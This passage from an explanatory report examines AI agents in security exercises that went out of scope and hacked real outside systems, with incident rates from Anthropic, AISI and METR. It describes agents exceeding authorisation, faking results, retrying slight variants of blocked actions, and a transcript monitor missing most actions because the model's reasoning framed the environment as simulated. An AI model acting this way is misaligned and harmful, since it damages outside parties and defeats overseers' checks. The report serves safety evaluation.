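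That gap affects nearly all of this evidence. In many of the simulations, the agent could reach the flag only by going out of scope, so a well-behaved agent had to fail. Those simulations measure how readily an agent stops. To learn whether it still pursues its objective under restraint, testers would have to add the same scope statement to exercises that can be solved within scope, and count the flags the agent captures.

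### How often it happens, and with which safeguards

These incidents don't establish how often agents go beyond their exercise in general. Anthropic initially found break-ins in six of the 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, or about 0.004%. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. METR (2026) found no evidence of any agent hacking an outsider in an initial scan of its own evaluations. These organisations used different models, tasks and instructions, and an agent with a solvable task and no route to the internet has little reason or opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic doesn't know how often an impossible task and unclear authorisation occur together in ordinary use.

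Searches can also miss cases. Anthropic overlooked the Opus 4.6 incident until it was gathering transcripts for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. METR had earlier documented 44 incidents across several companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, but according to The Decoder, these include many kinds of misconduct, such as faking results.

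The agents also ran without safeguards that the public versions have. Anthropic later tested its safeguards on the first three incidents and found that its filters against hacking would have blocked all three almost at once, because the instructions themselves describe an attack. These filters would effectively stop an attack agent from pursuing its objective at all.

A more selective safeguard checks each action before the agent takes it and, if it blocks the action, lets the agent try something else. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Opus 4.7's and only 7% of the internal model's. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 generally responded to a block by leaving the real company alone and continuing its reconnaissance, which is close to what a designer would want. Mythos 5 often tried a slight variation of the same action, a simple case of the nearest unblocked strategy.

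Anthropic also has a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.
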